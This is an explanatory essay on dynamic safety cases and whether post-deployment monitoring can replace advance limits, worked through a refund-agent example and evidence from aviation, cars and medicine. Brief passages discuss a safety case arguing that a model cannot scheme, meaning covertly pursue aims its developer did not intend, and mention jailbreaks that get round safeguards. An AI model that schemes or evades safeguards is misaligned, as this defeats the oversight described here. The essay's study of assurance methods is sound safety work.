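# Dynamic safety cases and post-deployment evidence: whether updating can replace limits set in advance

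## Safety cases and the proposal to keep them current

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In nuclear power, rail and offshore oil, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a facility (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to take up the idea.

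An approved safety case describes a system as it was on a particular day. Afterwards, the software changes, customers find new uses for it, and accidents expose mistakes in the reasoning. A dynamic safety case is one whose claims people check against operating evidence and revise while the system is in use. This is attractive for AI because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of a general-purpose model. It is much less clear whether revision can replace limits justified in advance, especially where nobody is collecting data. Revision may mostly reveal harms that have already happened.

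### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays money back. Before switching it on, the shop's engineers write a short safety case. Its top claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for handling refund requests over the coming year, meaning that wrongful refunds will stay below $250,000 and no customer will come to harm by following the agent's replies.

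Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result or a log, that establishes a fact. The argument is the bridge between them, the reasoning that makes this evidence a ground for that claim. The shop's engineers rest their top claim on three narrower ones:

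| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| No customer gets back more than $200 without an employee's approval | In 500 test requests for larger sums, the payment system held every payment | The agent can pay only through the payment system |
| Fewer than 1 conversation in 100 concerns anything but a refund | In a summer pilot, 20 conversations out of 4,000 did | Later customers will ask what the pilot's customers asked |
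| The agent cannot change customer records | In 300 attempts the model never managed to complete the shop's record-editing form | A model that fails in tests will fail in use |

Three months after release, a fraudster requests five refunds of $190 against a single $950 order, and the agent pays all five. The test results are still correct, since the payment system does hold any payment above $200. The argument was flawed because nobody had considered the total of several smaller payments.

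In December the engineers read a sample of transcripts and find that one conversation in ten is about something other than a refund, most often whether a faulty heater is safe to run until the replacement arrives. Then the model's supplier replaces it with a newer version, which fills in the record-editing form on the first try and changes a delivery address. The agent had always had access to the form, and the claim had held only because the old model was bad at filling it in. Lee and colleagues list updates outside the owner's control and capabilities discovered only after training among the features of AI that cause problems for classical safety cases.

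The incident, the usage pattern and the new capability are all defeaters, findings that undermine a claim or an inference in a safety case. In response, the engineers cap refunds per order and revoke the agent's access to the form. They also have to decide whether to test the heater advice or block it, which is harder because they know what customers asked but not whether anyone had a kitchen fire.

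### From nuclear licensing to the dynamic safety case

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the roots of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction there to 1965. Elsewhere, assurance mostly meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that method, because following rules gave a company little reason to assess its own system thoroughly. Safety cases require the company to explain why its system is safe.

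Engineers knew early on that safety cases would need upkeep. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes standards that required revision after changes but offered little advice on how to do it. Revision is difficult because requirements, arguments and evidence depend on one another, so one amendment can force many more, and these are hard to trace in poorly organised documents. Many cases helped to win approval and then sat unread, and critics called them shelf-ware.

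The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up for the aircraft. Haddon-Cave later told the Piper 25 conference that the exercise had produced a great deal of paper declaring the aircraft safe but had missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave (2017) called for safety cases to be "a living thing".

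The Nimrod fire supports that demand only indirectly. The ministry had outsourced the safety case in 2004–5, so it was at most a couple of years old when the aircraft burned, and it had been wrong from the start. Regular updates would have helped only if someone had used them to reconsider the list of hazards rather than to confirm it.

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a procedure to meet the general wish for safety cases that stay current. The four-page paper illustrates the procedure with an example from aviation but does not trial it. Its goal is proactive safety management. Habli's slides based on the paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe this as continuously computing how much confidence the safety argument deserves and revising the reasoning during operation. The data should include early signs of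 hazardous behaviour as well as actual failures.

The lifecycle has four steps, which Habli labels identify, monitor, analyse and respond. Engineers first identify where the case is uncertain and tie each uncertainty to something they can measure or assess, such as traffic density for an air traffic system. They then monitor these quantities and analyse whether any has crossed a threshold and how that affects confidence in the connected claims. One way to connect a measurement to a claim is to use a safety performance indicator, whose violation shows that the claim is false. The response follows rules the engineers wrote earlier. If traffic grows denser than the case assumed, a rule removes the parts of the argument that depended on the assumption. If confidence in a claim falls too low, another rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence behind it.

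Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a presentation on later work at NASA, worked out part of the arithmetic. Engineers assign a hazardous event an expected upper bound on its probability, *p* = *m*/*N*, equivalent to *m* occurrences in *N* missions or simulation runs. Over the next *k* missions, they should see about *kp* occurrences. If they see more, they recompute the estimate with the new missions included. Otherwise, they leave it unchanged.

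For an event with *m* = 2 and *N* = 2,000, *p* is 1 in 1,000, so the engineers expect five occurrences in the next 5,000 missions. If they count twelve, the new estimate is 14 in 7,000, or 1 in 500, and the threshold for the following 5,000 missions rises to ten. The alarm threshold is now higher because the system turned out worse than expected. To guard against this, the engineers also use the revised estimate to recalculate the probability of the accident that the event could lead to. If the result exceeds a separate target level of safety for that accident, the operator ceases operation. In this version of dynamic assurance, updating therefore takes place within a limit set in advance.

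### The dispute over the deployment decision

Feakins, Habli and Morgan draw on the older engineering tradition of safety cases to criticize how AI researchers have used them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates. Feakins and colleagues argue that most of this work concentrates on a single moment, the decision to deploy. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework is one of the field's foundations, wrote of a "deployment window" and said they were focusing on deployment decisions. In Feakins and colleagues' view, the resulting argument is that a model is safe to release because its developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong.

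Approval works differently for aircraft engines. Engineers make choices throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm, and testing the engine against a bird strike is one step among many. The equivalent process for AI would include decisions about training data, such as whether to leave out material on chemical and biological weapons, and a decision about whether to build an architecture whose reasoning people cannot follow. It would continue after release until the developer retires the system.

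Much of this criticism is about design, so it supports updating less than the phrase "through-life assurance" suggests. A developer who removes weapons data before training, for example, is trying to narrow what the model can do before anyone uses it, which is more like a limit set in advance than a later revision.

The reply is that someone has to decide at deployment whether to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as a way to inform "go/no go" decisions about whether to build, deploy, buy or license a system. A board or regulator deciding in March cannot consult operating data from June, and if it decides to publish a model's weights, revising the safety case later will not make it possible to withdraw them. The decision also needs a standard for acceptable risk. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷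 or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

Their sketch also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year's expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training, and it requires a new safety case once developments have used up that allowance. After release, they want the developer to keep checking its estimates, for instance by comparing the assumed and actual success rates of a technique for making the model refuse harmful requests. A new jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, could trigger an update. On paper, the two camps are closer than the criticism implies. The reply is right that a decision needs a date, but approval can come with conditions and a time limit, whether or not the law requires the developer to review it.

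Practice lags behind both positions. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on it. They could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as exploratory research. The closest thing they found to a period of validity was an assumption in the model's documentation that if a model stayed below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular round of tests would lack that capability too.

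The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the argument depends on the model being poor at stealth or at situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and the developer is actively working to add some of the abilities involved. Situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth also make an AI product more useful.

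There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer, a question that underlies the whole dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field and are not hostile to it, found little serious research on the point. The main study they could cite relied on a literature review and interviews with practitioners, and they describe accounts of successful big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They say research is scarce because companies seldom publish their safety cases, accidents are rare, and no management will pay to assure the same system twice for comparison. They warn that adopting new methods without evidence could make industrial practice worse, but they do not conclude that safety cases are useless.

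One of the results they imagine future research producing is that a hard search across several organisations found no incident or accident that had ever changed the high-level structure of a safety case. They invented this finding to show what a useful result would look like. For updating to work as its proponents hope, a finding like this would have to be false.

### Bounding a harm, catching its precursors, detecting it afterwards

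If the shop lets the refund agent pay only from an account that receives $20,000 a month and cannot go into overdraft, the agent can lose at most $240,000 over the year, whatever it does and whether or not anyone notices. This is a prior bound, an upper limit on the probability or size of a harm, justified before the system meets the conditions in question. The engineers can establish it without any experience with fraudsters, but they must know that the account is the only way for money to leave.

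A precursor is an event that does no serious harm but shows how serious harm could arise. If an honest customer had once received two deserved refunds of $150 on one order, each within the limit, an alert engineer could have foreseen the fraud. Such a warning protects the shop only if the harmless event happens first, someone records it and understands what it means, and the flaw is fixed before the fraudster arrives.

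Detection comes after the harm. An accountant finds the five payments at the end of the month, the engineers cap refunds per order, and the next attempt fails. For small, frequent losses this may be nearly as good as prevention, since the engineers learn what to fix from the first few. But if a harm is large or irreversible, the first case may be the one that needed to be prevented.

Updating a safety case uses warnings and detections. It can also lead to a new bound for the next period, as when the shop lowers the monthly sum, but the new bound does nothing about harm that occurred while the evidence was coming in. The question is therefore for which harms a warning or detection, followed by a revision, can replace a bound set in advance.

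The question is hardest in an unmonitored domain, an area where the system has effects but no one collects data that would reveal harm. The shop's log contains every word the agent wrote about heaters but nothing about what happened in customers' homes, so the shop will get no warning of harm there and will not detect it when it occurs. Updating could still help if the shop began collecting data from those homes in time, or if it could reliably infer something about the heaters from evidence in a domain it does monitor.

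Habli's slides also address a related worry, that accidents may come as total surprises. Habli writes that almost all theories of safety indicate they rarely do. The information is out there, but it is hard to find or complicated to analyse, or people give it low priority. This is persuasive in aviation. The NASA presentation uses the example of an aircraft that steers itself along the ground and must not leave the side of the runway. Engineers can estimate its distance from the centreline from moment to moment because people built instruments to gather that information.

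A general-purpose model has no such short list of harms. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually for a system that many people can use in open-ended ways, and they suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead. The range of uses also makes monitoring difficult. The developer may see the text that passes between the user and the model, but the consequences appear in a clinic, a company's accounts or a school, where the people who see them may not know that a model was involved and have no reason to report to its maker. Even within one company, the extent of a model's use can be unclear. The reviewers of the Gemini case could not establish whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and is responsible for Search, Android and Chrome. To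 collect data on a kind of harm, someone must first think of it and then get access to the place where it would appear, and each new use of the model adds another place to monitor.

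## Linking claims to measurements that can refute them

Operating data can change a safety case only if the owners of the case have decided which results would count against which claim. Some of the most detailed rules for doing this were written for self-driving cars. In April 2020 Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards organisation, issued UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. In a presentation on the standard, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) call feedback after deployment essential. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are meant to provide this feedback by showing whether a vehicle behaves safely and whether the assumptions in its safety case hold.

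### How UL 4600 defines an indicator

Under UL 4600, a safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed this wording because people were applying the term to figures that had little to do with safety. Smooth cornering, for instance, makes passengers comfortable, but it is an ordinary performance indicator unless a claim in the safety case depends on it.

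A metric also needs a threshold before it can refute a claim. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough in a car whose other sensors catch them, but unacceptable in a car that relies on that camera. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold by working out how many misses each car can tolerate.

The metric can describe equipment or maintenance as well as the vehicle's behaviour on the road. Examples in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) include how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects occur in maintenance and inspection.

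The engineers at the online shop could attach an SPI to each of the three claims under their refund agent's top claim:

| Claim | Metric | Violation | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No customer gets back more than $200 without an employee's approval | Unapproved total paid on any one order, recalculated after each payment | Total above $200 | The fraud, at the second payment of $190 |
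| Fewer than 1 conversation in 100 concerns anything but a refund | Off-topic conversations in a random sample of 400 a month, labelled by an employee | 9 or more | The heater questions, in the first sample that contained enough of them |
| The agent cannot change customer records | Successful edits in 300 test attempts, repeated for each new model version | 1 or more | The new model's ability to fill in the form, before it changed an address |

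The shop has no usable metric for the part of the top claim about harm from the agent's replies. It could count complaints, but a customer whose heater caught fire might complain only to the manufacturer.

### From a violation to a revised safety case

In December's sample of 400 conversations, 41 are counted as off-topic because customers asked about heaters. The engineers have to find out why the claim failed before they can decide what to change. Fratrik and Nneji list testing, operations, procedures and training data among the places to look for a root cause. In this case the transcripts are enough to find it. The pilot ran in summer, when hardly anyone was using a heater, so its customers were a poor guide to later ones. Any other claim that rests on the pilot now needs checking, even if its SPI is well within its threshold.

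The engineers can then revise the claim to allow 15 off-topic conversations in 100, restrict use by having the agent decline every question that is not about a refund, or change the system to route questions about product safety to an employee. Revising the claim takes the least work and stops the alarm immediately. It is also the easiest option to abuse, because a higher limit does not make the heater advice safer. The engineers would need new evidence about the quality of that advice to justify the new limit.

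*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, proposes settling some of this beforehand. For each condition they monitor, engineers should write down the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The UL 4600 definition covers only the first part of this list. The paper adds that monitors can also fail, for instance because their information is stale or operators receive too many alerts.

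A company may also be reluctant to learn that its safety case is wrong. *SEAMS Keynote talk* (Koopman, 2022) describes a "useful fiction" in the car industry that vehicles were safe for life once deployed. Evidence of a defect was therefore unwelcome, and companies too often denied or minimised it to avoid blame and expensive recalls. Koopman wants engineers to treat automatically generated incident reports as part of their daily work.

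None of this measures how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024) add that measurement in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, again using NASA's self-steering aircraft as the example. One of the aircraft's safeguards switches off the camera-based position estimate when that estimate goes wrong. The safeguard fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, which gives an estimated reliability of 75%. The SPI allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations under the same conditions.

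After release, the operator lets the safeguard act later than the design specified so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. The safeguard then fails in 4 of 10 operations. Combining these operations with the tests gives a new estimated success rate of (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or about 71%. The same ten operations also raise the estimated frequency of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 operations.

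The risk is now 1.49 times the approved baseline, although it stays within the same broad risk category. The operator then tolerates larger deviations from the centreline and lets emergency braking start later. These changes raise the estimated risk to about 24 in 100,000, which violates the target level of safety even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this practical drift. Operators loosen safeguards for ordinary commercial reasons, and the lack of accidents hides the rising risk. Engineers can detect this drift only if they keep counting failures against the original requirement after the operator has relaxed it.

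The figures are invented to illustrate the method. The threshold is poor because a safeguard that worked exactly 75% of the time, as in the tests, would still fail three or more times in about 47% of ten-operation samples. But the example shows how engineers can use an SPI to detect growing danger before anyone is hurt. They can do this because they already have a model of how a failed safeguard leads to an aircraft leaving the runway. The shop has no such model connecting 41 conversations to the number of kitchen fires.

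### Why staying within the threshold proves little

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a violated safety performance indicator (SPI) refutes its claim, but a claim can be false even when its SPI stays within the threshold. The metric usually captures only some of the ways the claim could fail.

Suppose the shop had measured the largest single payment instead of the total for each order. Each payment to the fraudster was $190, so this SPI would have stayed below $200 however many payments the agent made. The order total is a better metric, but a customer who splits a fraud between two orders can still get back more than $200 without triggering it. The engineers could keep refining the metric, but each time they would first have to think of another way to evade it.

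Sampling error can also hide a false claim. If the true share of off-topic conversations were 2 in 100, twice the claimed limit, a sample of 400 would still contain eight or fewer in about 59% of months, and the SPI would not show that the claim was false. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms. At the current threshold, a true rate of exactly 1 in 100 produces a violation in about 2% of months.

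Strictly, even a violation does not always refute a claim about a rate, though it can make the claim very hard to believe. Koopman and Kane describe a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If a car has such an incident, it may be the one the case allowed for, and engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history to tell. But one reliable observation is enough to refute a claim that something never happens.

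It seems natural to give a claim some credit for months without a violation. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, observe that in a purely qualitative safety case an SPI can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. They use a calculus called subjective logic to express a more gradual effect. From *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, it assigns a claim

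- belief *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2),
- disbelief *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2),
- and uncertainty 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Their example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. These results give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. The engineers then add some uncertainty by hand because the test data may be unrepresentative. In operation, periods without violations gradually raise confidence, and a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

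Herd and Heinemann depart from ordinary Bayesian updating so that their method reacts quickly to bad news. That is sensible for an alarm, but the resulting number is not a probability that the claim is true, let alone a limit on the probability of harm.

Their demonstration also depends on information that is hard to get in real use. The metric is the proportion of nearby cones that the detector misses, which a simulator can calculate because it has a record of every cone. A car on a real road would need another source of data to identify the cones its detector missed. The shop would likewise need someone to check the agent's heater advice, because the agent's own transcripts cannot show whether it was right.

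### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators measure harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn of them beforehand. Examples include unexpected activations of a fail-safe (Ratiu and colleagues) and the number of objects that a perception system classifies with low confidence (Herd and Heinemann).

Lagging indicators tend to belong to claims near the top of the safety case, about accidents and losses, while leading indicators tend to belong to claims further down, about components and assumptions. Failures lower down are more common and usually less serious, because other safeguards stop most of them from causing accidents. They therefore provide more data, and provide it earlier.

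A note in UL 4600 (numbered 16.2.2.6.2) rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. If collisions were the only metric, engineers would learn of a dangerous fault only after it had injured people. Koopman's 2022 talk describes the aim of monitoring as finding and correcting problems in a way that avoids "most loss events", which leaves room for some unforeseen losses.

Leading indicators have their own weakness, because someone has to show that they predict anything. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing what leading metrics predicted with what lagging metrics later showed, and recalibrating the leading metrics to match. This is good practice, but it means that confidence in the warnings depends partly on a record of harm. Engineers have fewer cases to compare when the harm is rarer and more serious.

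The shop's SPIs vary in how much warning they give. Testing each new model on the record-editing form gives early warning, since the engineers can keep the model away from customers until they have revoked its access. The order total is a lagging indicator, because the money is gone by the time the total exceeds $200, though the shop can still stop the remaining three payments. The topic SPI looks like a leading indicator, because off-topic conversations come before any fire that the heater advice might cause, but without data from customers' homes nobody can check whether it predicts fires.

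### An argument for SPIs, and eleven ways to attack it

Engineers often adopt SPIs without explaining why SPIs should keep a safety case valid. Ratiu and colleagues, most of them at Volkswagen companies or the University of Stuttgart, wrote out the missing argument. Its top claim is that a company's use of SPIs keeps the safety case valid throughout the product's life.

For this to be true, the company must first define enough indicators. Its lagging SPIs must capture every system-level incident, loss and near miss, its leading SPIs must predict losses early enough for people to react, and together they must cover the important parts of the safety case. The company must then collect violations reliably, analyse them in time and look for root causes. Finally, it must respond by updating the safety case and its indicators, restricting operation (from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet)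 or changing the system.

The paper then attacks its own argument with eleven challenge claims. For these it proposes eight "meta-SPIs", indicators that watch whether the other indicators are working. The numbering in the table follows the paper:

| Challenge claims | Meta-SPI that would support them |
|---|---|
| 1. In a complex system and an open, changing world, no set of SPIs can sufficiently detect failures of the safety case | 1. A system-level loss occurs without any violation of a lower-level SPI |
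| 2. SPIs miss too many violations of their own claims<br>3. Leading SPIs may not predict well enough<br>4. The safety case is too large for SPIs to cover every branch | 2. An SPI on a higher-level claim shows a violation while those on lower-level claims show none |
| 5. Leading SPIs may not leave enough time to respond before a loss | 3. New violations of an SPI arrive before analysts have finished with the earlier ones |
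| 6. Analysts may not find causes quickly or precisely enough | 4. Analysts find no conclusive cause for a violation |
| 7. Correlations between violations may not reveal every relevant change in the system<br>8. Other operating data may not improve the SPIs enough | 5. Violations continue, and neither correlations nor additional data explain them |
| 9. The response may be too late or ineffective | 6. Violations of the same SPI continue after the response |
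| 10. Revised SPIs may not be much better at testing the safety case | 7. Violations of higher-level claims still come as a surprise after the revision |
| 11. Restricting operation may not prevent losses | 8. Violations continue under the restriction |

The challenges about coverage are the most damaging to the idea that updating can replace limits set in advance. If the engineers overlooked a kind of harm when they wrote the safety case, they probably also failed to create an SPI for it. Meta-SPI 1 is supposed to expose such gaps, but it can do so only after a loss, so the company learns that its warnings were inadequate too late to prevent the first one.

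Meta-SPI 1 also works only if someone records the loss. If a customer's heater starts a fire and the shop never hears of it, meta-SPI 1 stays within its threshold, as do the other SPIs. Here too, a surprise can show that the set of SPIs is inadequate, but a long period without one does not establish that the set is adequate.

Meta-SPI 1 becomes more useful after the first loss, especially when losses are small and frequent. Suppose the shop records 20 wrongful refunds in a quarter, and 15 of them occurred without any earlier change in its leading indicators. The engineers would have good reason to distrust those indicators for larger frauds that have not happened yet, and to lower the agent's payout limit before one occurs.

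Some of the other meta-SPIs at least partly avoid the difficulty. Meta-SPI 2 can respond to a near miss, provided the company has an SPI for near misses and the near miss comes before the accident. Meta-SPI 3 does not require a loss. If violations of the topic SPI arrive faster than the engineers can investigate them, the shop knows it is falling behind and can restrict the agent before anyone has worked out what is wrong. The shop's own records provide all the data for this, but they cover only the problems for which it already has indicators.

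Even a prompt warning can come too late. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which discusses the Gemini case, cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software release in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Meta-SPI 6 can show afterwards that a response was ineffective, but how much harm occurs in the meantime depends on how quickly the damage accumulates.

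Ratiu and colleagues challenged the rest of their argument but not the claim that the company can collect SPI data dependably, which they considered less uncertain. That may be reasonable for a fleet of connected cars, since the manufacturer builds the sensors and the data link. But it may be the weakest claim for a general-purpose AI model, whose effects often occur where its developer has no access. Ratiu and colleagues call their paper an initial step and their set of meta-SPIs incomplete, and they had not yet validated the meta-SPIs in practice.

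### Templates and update triggers for AI

Lee and colleagues examined how people construct safety cases for AI by reviewing 112 studies published up to August 2025. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to operational monitoring and to decisions about what to do with the results. Many also left their acceptance criteria vague, or did not say how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was.

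More of the studies, 17 of the 112 by the review's own classification, explicitly use operational or field data as evidence, compared with roughly 40 that use tests and other direct evaluations. But operating data can support a claim at approval without anyone arranging to check whether later data refute it. The 10% figure describes published research, including some older work that is not about AI, so it does not show how many companies monitor their claims.

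To make revision more systematic, Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates. Anyone filling one in must state the thresholds and the system used for comparison, if there is one, along with quality criteria for the evidence and the triggers that require the owner to validate the case again. Their template for systems that keep changing has the top claim that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. Four things support it:

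- a controlled procedure for making updates and reversing them;
- tests that find no statistically significant deterioration from the previous version or another reference system;
- SPIs that remain within bounds declared beforehand;
- an audit trail showing that someone revalidated and approved the revised case.

Comparing each version only with the one before it could allow something like practical drift. If every update raised the rate of wrongful refunds by a tenth, a modest test might never find a significant difference, but ten updates would raise a rate of 1% to 2.6%. Denney and Pai avoid this by dividing the current risk by the approved baseline, so that small increases add up. An owner using the template could likewise compare each version with the one originally approved.

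*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) gives examples of suitable triggers, proposing that checks on an AI agent run at regular intervals and whenever its model, information sources, permissions or tool interfaces change. The checks are meant to detect operational failures, such as a lost connection to a data source, not to prove that the agent's open-ended answers are correct.

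A trigger works only if the owner notices the change. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) warns that a provider can replace a model without changing its name, and the system built on it will keep returning results as before. The shop's records SPI has this weakness, because the engineers repeat the test only when they know the model has changed. Running it every night as well would limit how long an unannounced change could go undetected. The same paper treats an evaluation as evidence only for a particular claim, configuration, period and decision. For vehicles, UL 4600 similarly requires companies to record which configuration each piece of SPI data came from.

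Lee and colleagues tested their approach on a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people assessing bids for government contracts. No one could say which assessments were correct, so they compared how often the two reviewers gave inconsistent assessments. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two humans, against a limit of 5%. They concluded that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

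The metric is too narrow for that conclusion. If the AI and the human both favour the same undeserving bidder, their agreement improves the score. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is also tiny for 200 cases. Lee and colleagues recommend continued monitoring, but the case study does not follow the system through an update, so it does not test whether their triggers would lead anyone to revise the safety case.

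The Dynamic Safety Case Management System, which Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed in 2024, comes closest to the full cycle. Lee and colleagues describe it as a concept for revising safety cases systematically and partly automatically as an AI system changes. It links claims to the AI system's current state by using SPIs and "Checkable Safety Arguments" to connect them to live metrics. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues demonstrated it on a safety case template for cyber risks.

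Lee and colleagues present their templates as an extension that clarifies which kinds of claim and evidence change over time and what should trigger an update. They also expect dynamic safety cases to be hard to run at the scale of frontier AI. Operating data may arrive faster than people can assess it, automatically revising an argument's structure is computationally difficult, and the data and tools lack common standards.

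There is still little evidence from working systems. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, found few practical applications, and chose to study robots that work alongside people, which have measurable safety features such as limits on force and speed. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible-AI principles into practice in machine-learning systems. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production settings. The mechanisms they described could often detect or document a problem, but rarely connected the signal to a person accountable for acting on it. The two reviewers who screened the studies often disagreed about which to include, so other reviewers might have selected a different sample.

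## Which effects are observed after deployment

A safety performance indicator can reflect only recorded events. Coverage is the probability that, if a harmful event occurs, someone records it and the record reaches the people who maintain the safety case. Within one product, coverage can be high for a minor harm and close to zero for a serious one.

### From a kitchen fire to the engineers

Suppose a customer of the online shop follows the refund agent's advice, keeps using a faulty heater and has a kitchen fire. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with the agent's reply and report it to the shop. The report then has to get past customer service to the engineers. Each step can happen only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so coverage is the product of the four conditional probabilities. The table uses invented numbers to compare the fire with a parcel that goes astray because the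 agent changed the delivery address.

| Step | Kitchen fire | Misdirected parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| They connect it with the agent or the shop | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| They report it to the shop | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The report reaches the engineers | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Coverage | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The engineers would hear about nearly half of the misdirected parcels but only one in 33 fires. Anyone whose parcel is missing will contact the shop, while someone whose heater has caught fire will probably blame the heater.

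Improving the shop's internal procedures would not help much. If customer service forwarded every report to the engineers, coverage of fires would rise from 3% to 5%. If half of the victims, instead of a tenth, connected the fire with the advice, coverage would rise to 15%.

A second channel may also help less than expected. Two independent channels that each catch 3% of fires would together catch 5.9%. But if an insurer's investigator learns about the advice only when the customer remembers it, the insurer will mostly miss the same fires as the shop.

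### Measured coverage in medicine

Working out coverage requires, besides the reports, a second, more thorough count of the same events. Medical researchers have made several such counts, including one of harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), from the Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG), starts from 299 harm events that reviewers found in the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018.

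The hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. They had captured 94 in their own incident reporting or other surveillance systems, and had reported 12 to an outside body. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94, and they reported 5 of those. They reported another 7 voluntarily. By these sample counts, hospitals reported about 4.5% of the harm events externally. The true share may be somewhat higher, because HHS OIG counted "don't know" as not reported and could not include confidential reports to patient safety organisations. Two of the events that hospitals should have reported to their state, but did not, had contributed to a patient's death.

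The companion report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, gives some reasons why hospitals miss harm events. Staff often did not consider an event to be harm, in many cases because their hospital defined harm narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements. Coverage can improve, though. In 2012 the same office found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, compared with 49% in the newer study.

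Reports of side effects from medicines are similarly incomplete. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared official reports with more intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of reactions were never reported to the official system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. This range makes it hard to correct for the missing reports, because 60 reports could mean about 330 cases if 82% go unreported, or 3,000 if 98% do.

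In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for more serious ones. In hospitals, it stayed at 95% for more serious reactions. The median was still 85% in studies of particular severe reactions to particular drugs. Doctors prescribe these drugs and have learned to look for their side effects.

Reporting can be useful even when coverage is low. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a scoping review, notes that voluntary reports can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that trials missed. A few reports can be enough if the reaction is unusual. But if a drug slightly increases the number of heart attacks, each doctor sees only a heart attack that might have happened anyway. Similarly, a few reports could reveal that a chatbot tells people to make a dangerous mixture of cleaning products,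 but they could not reveal that it makes anxious people slightly more anxious.

### Reports about AI medical devices

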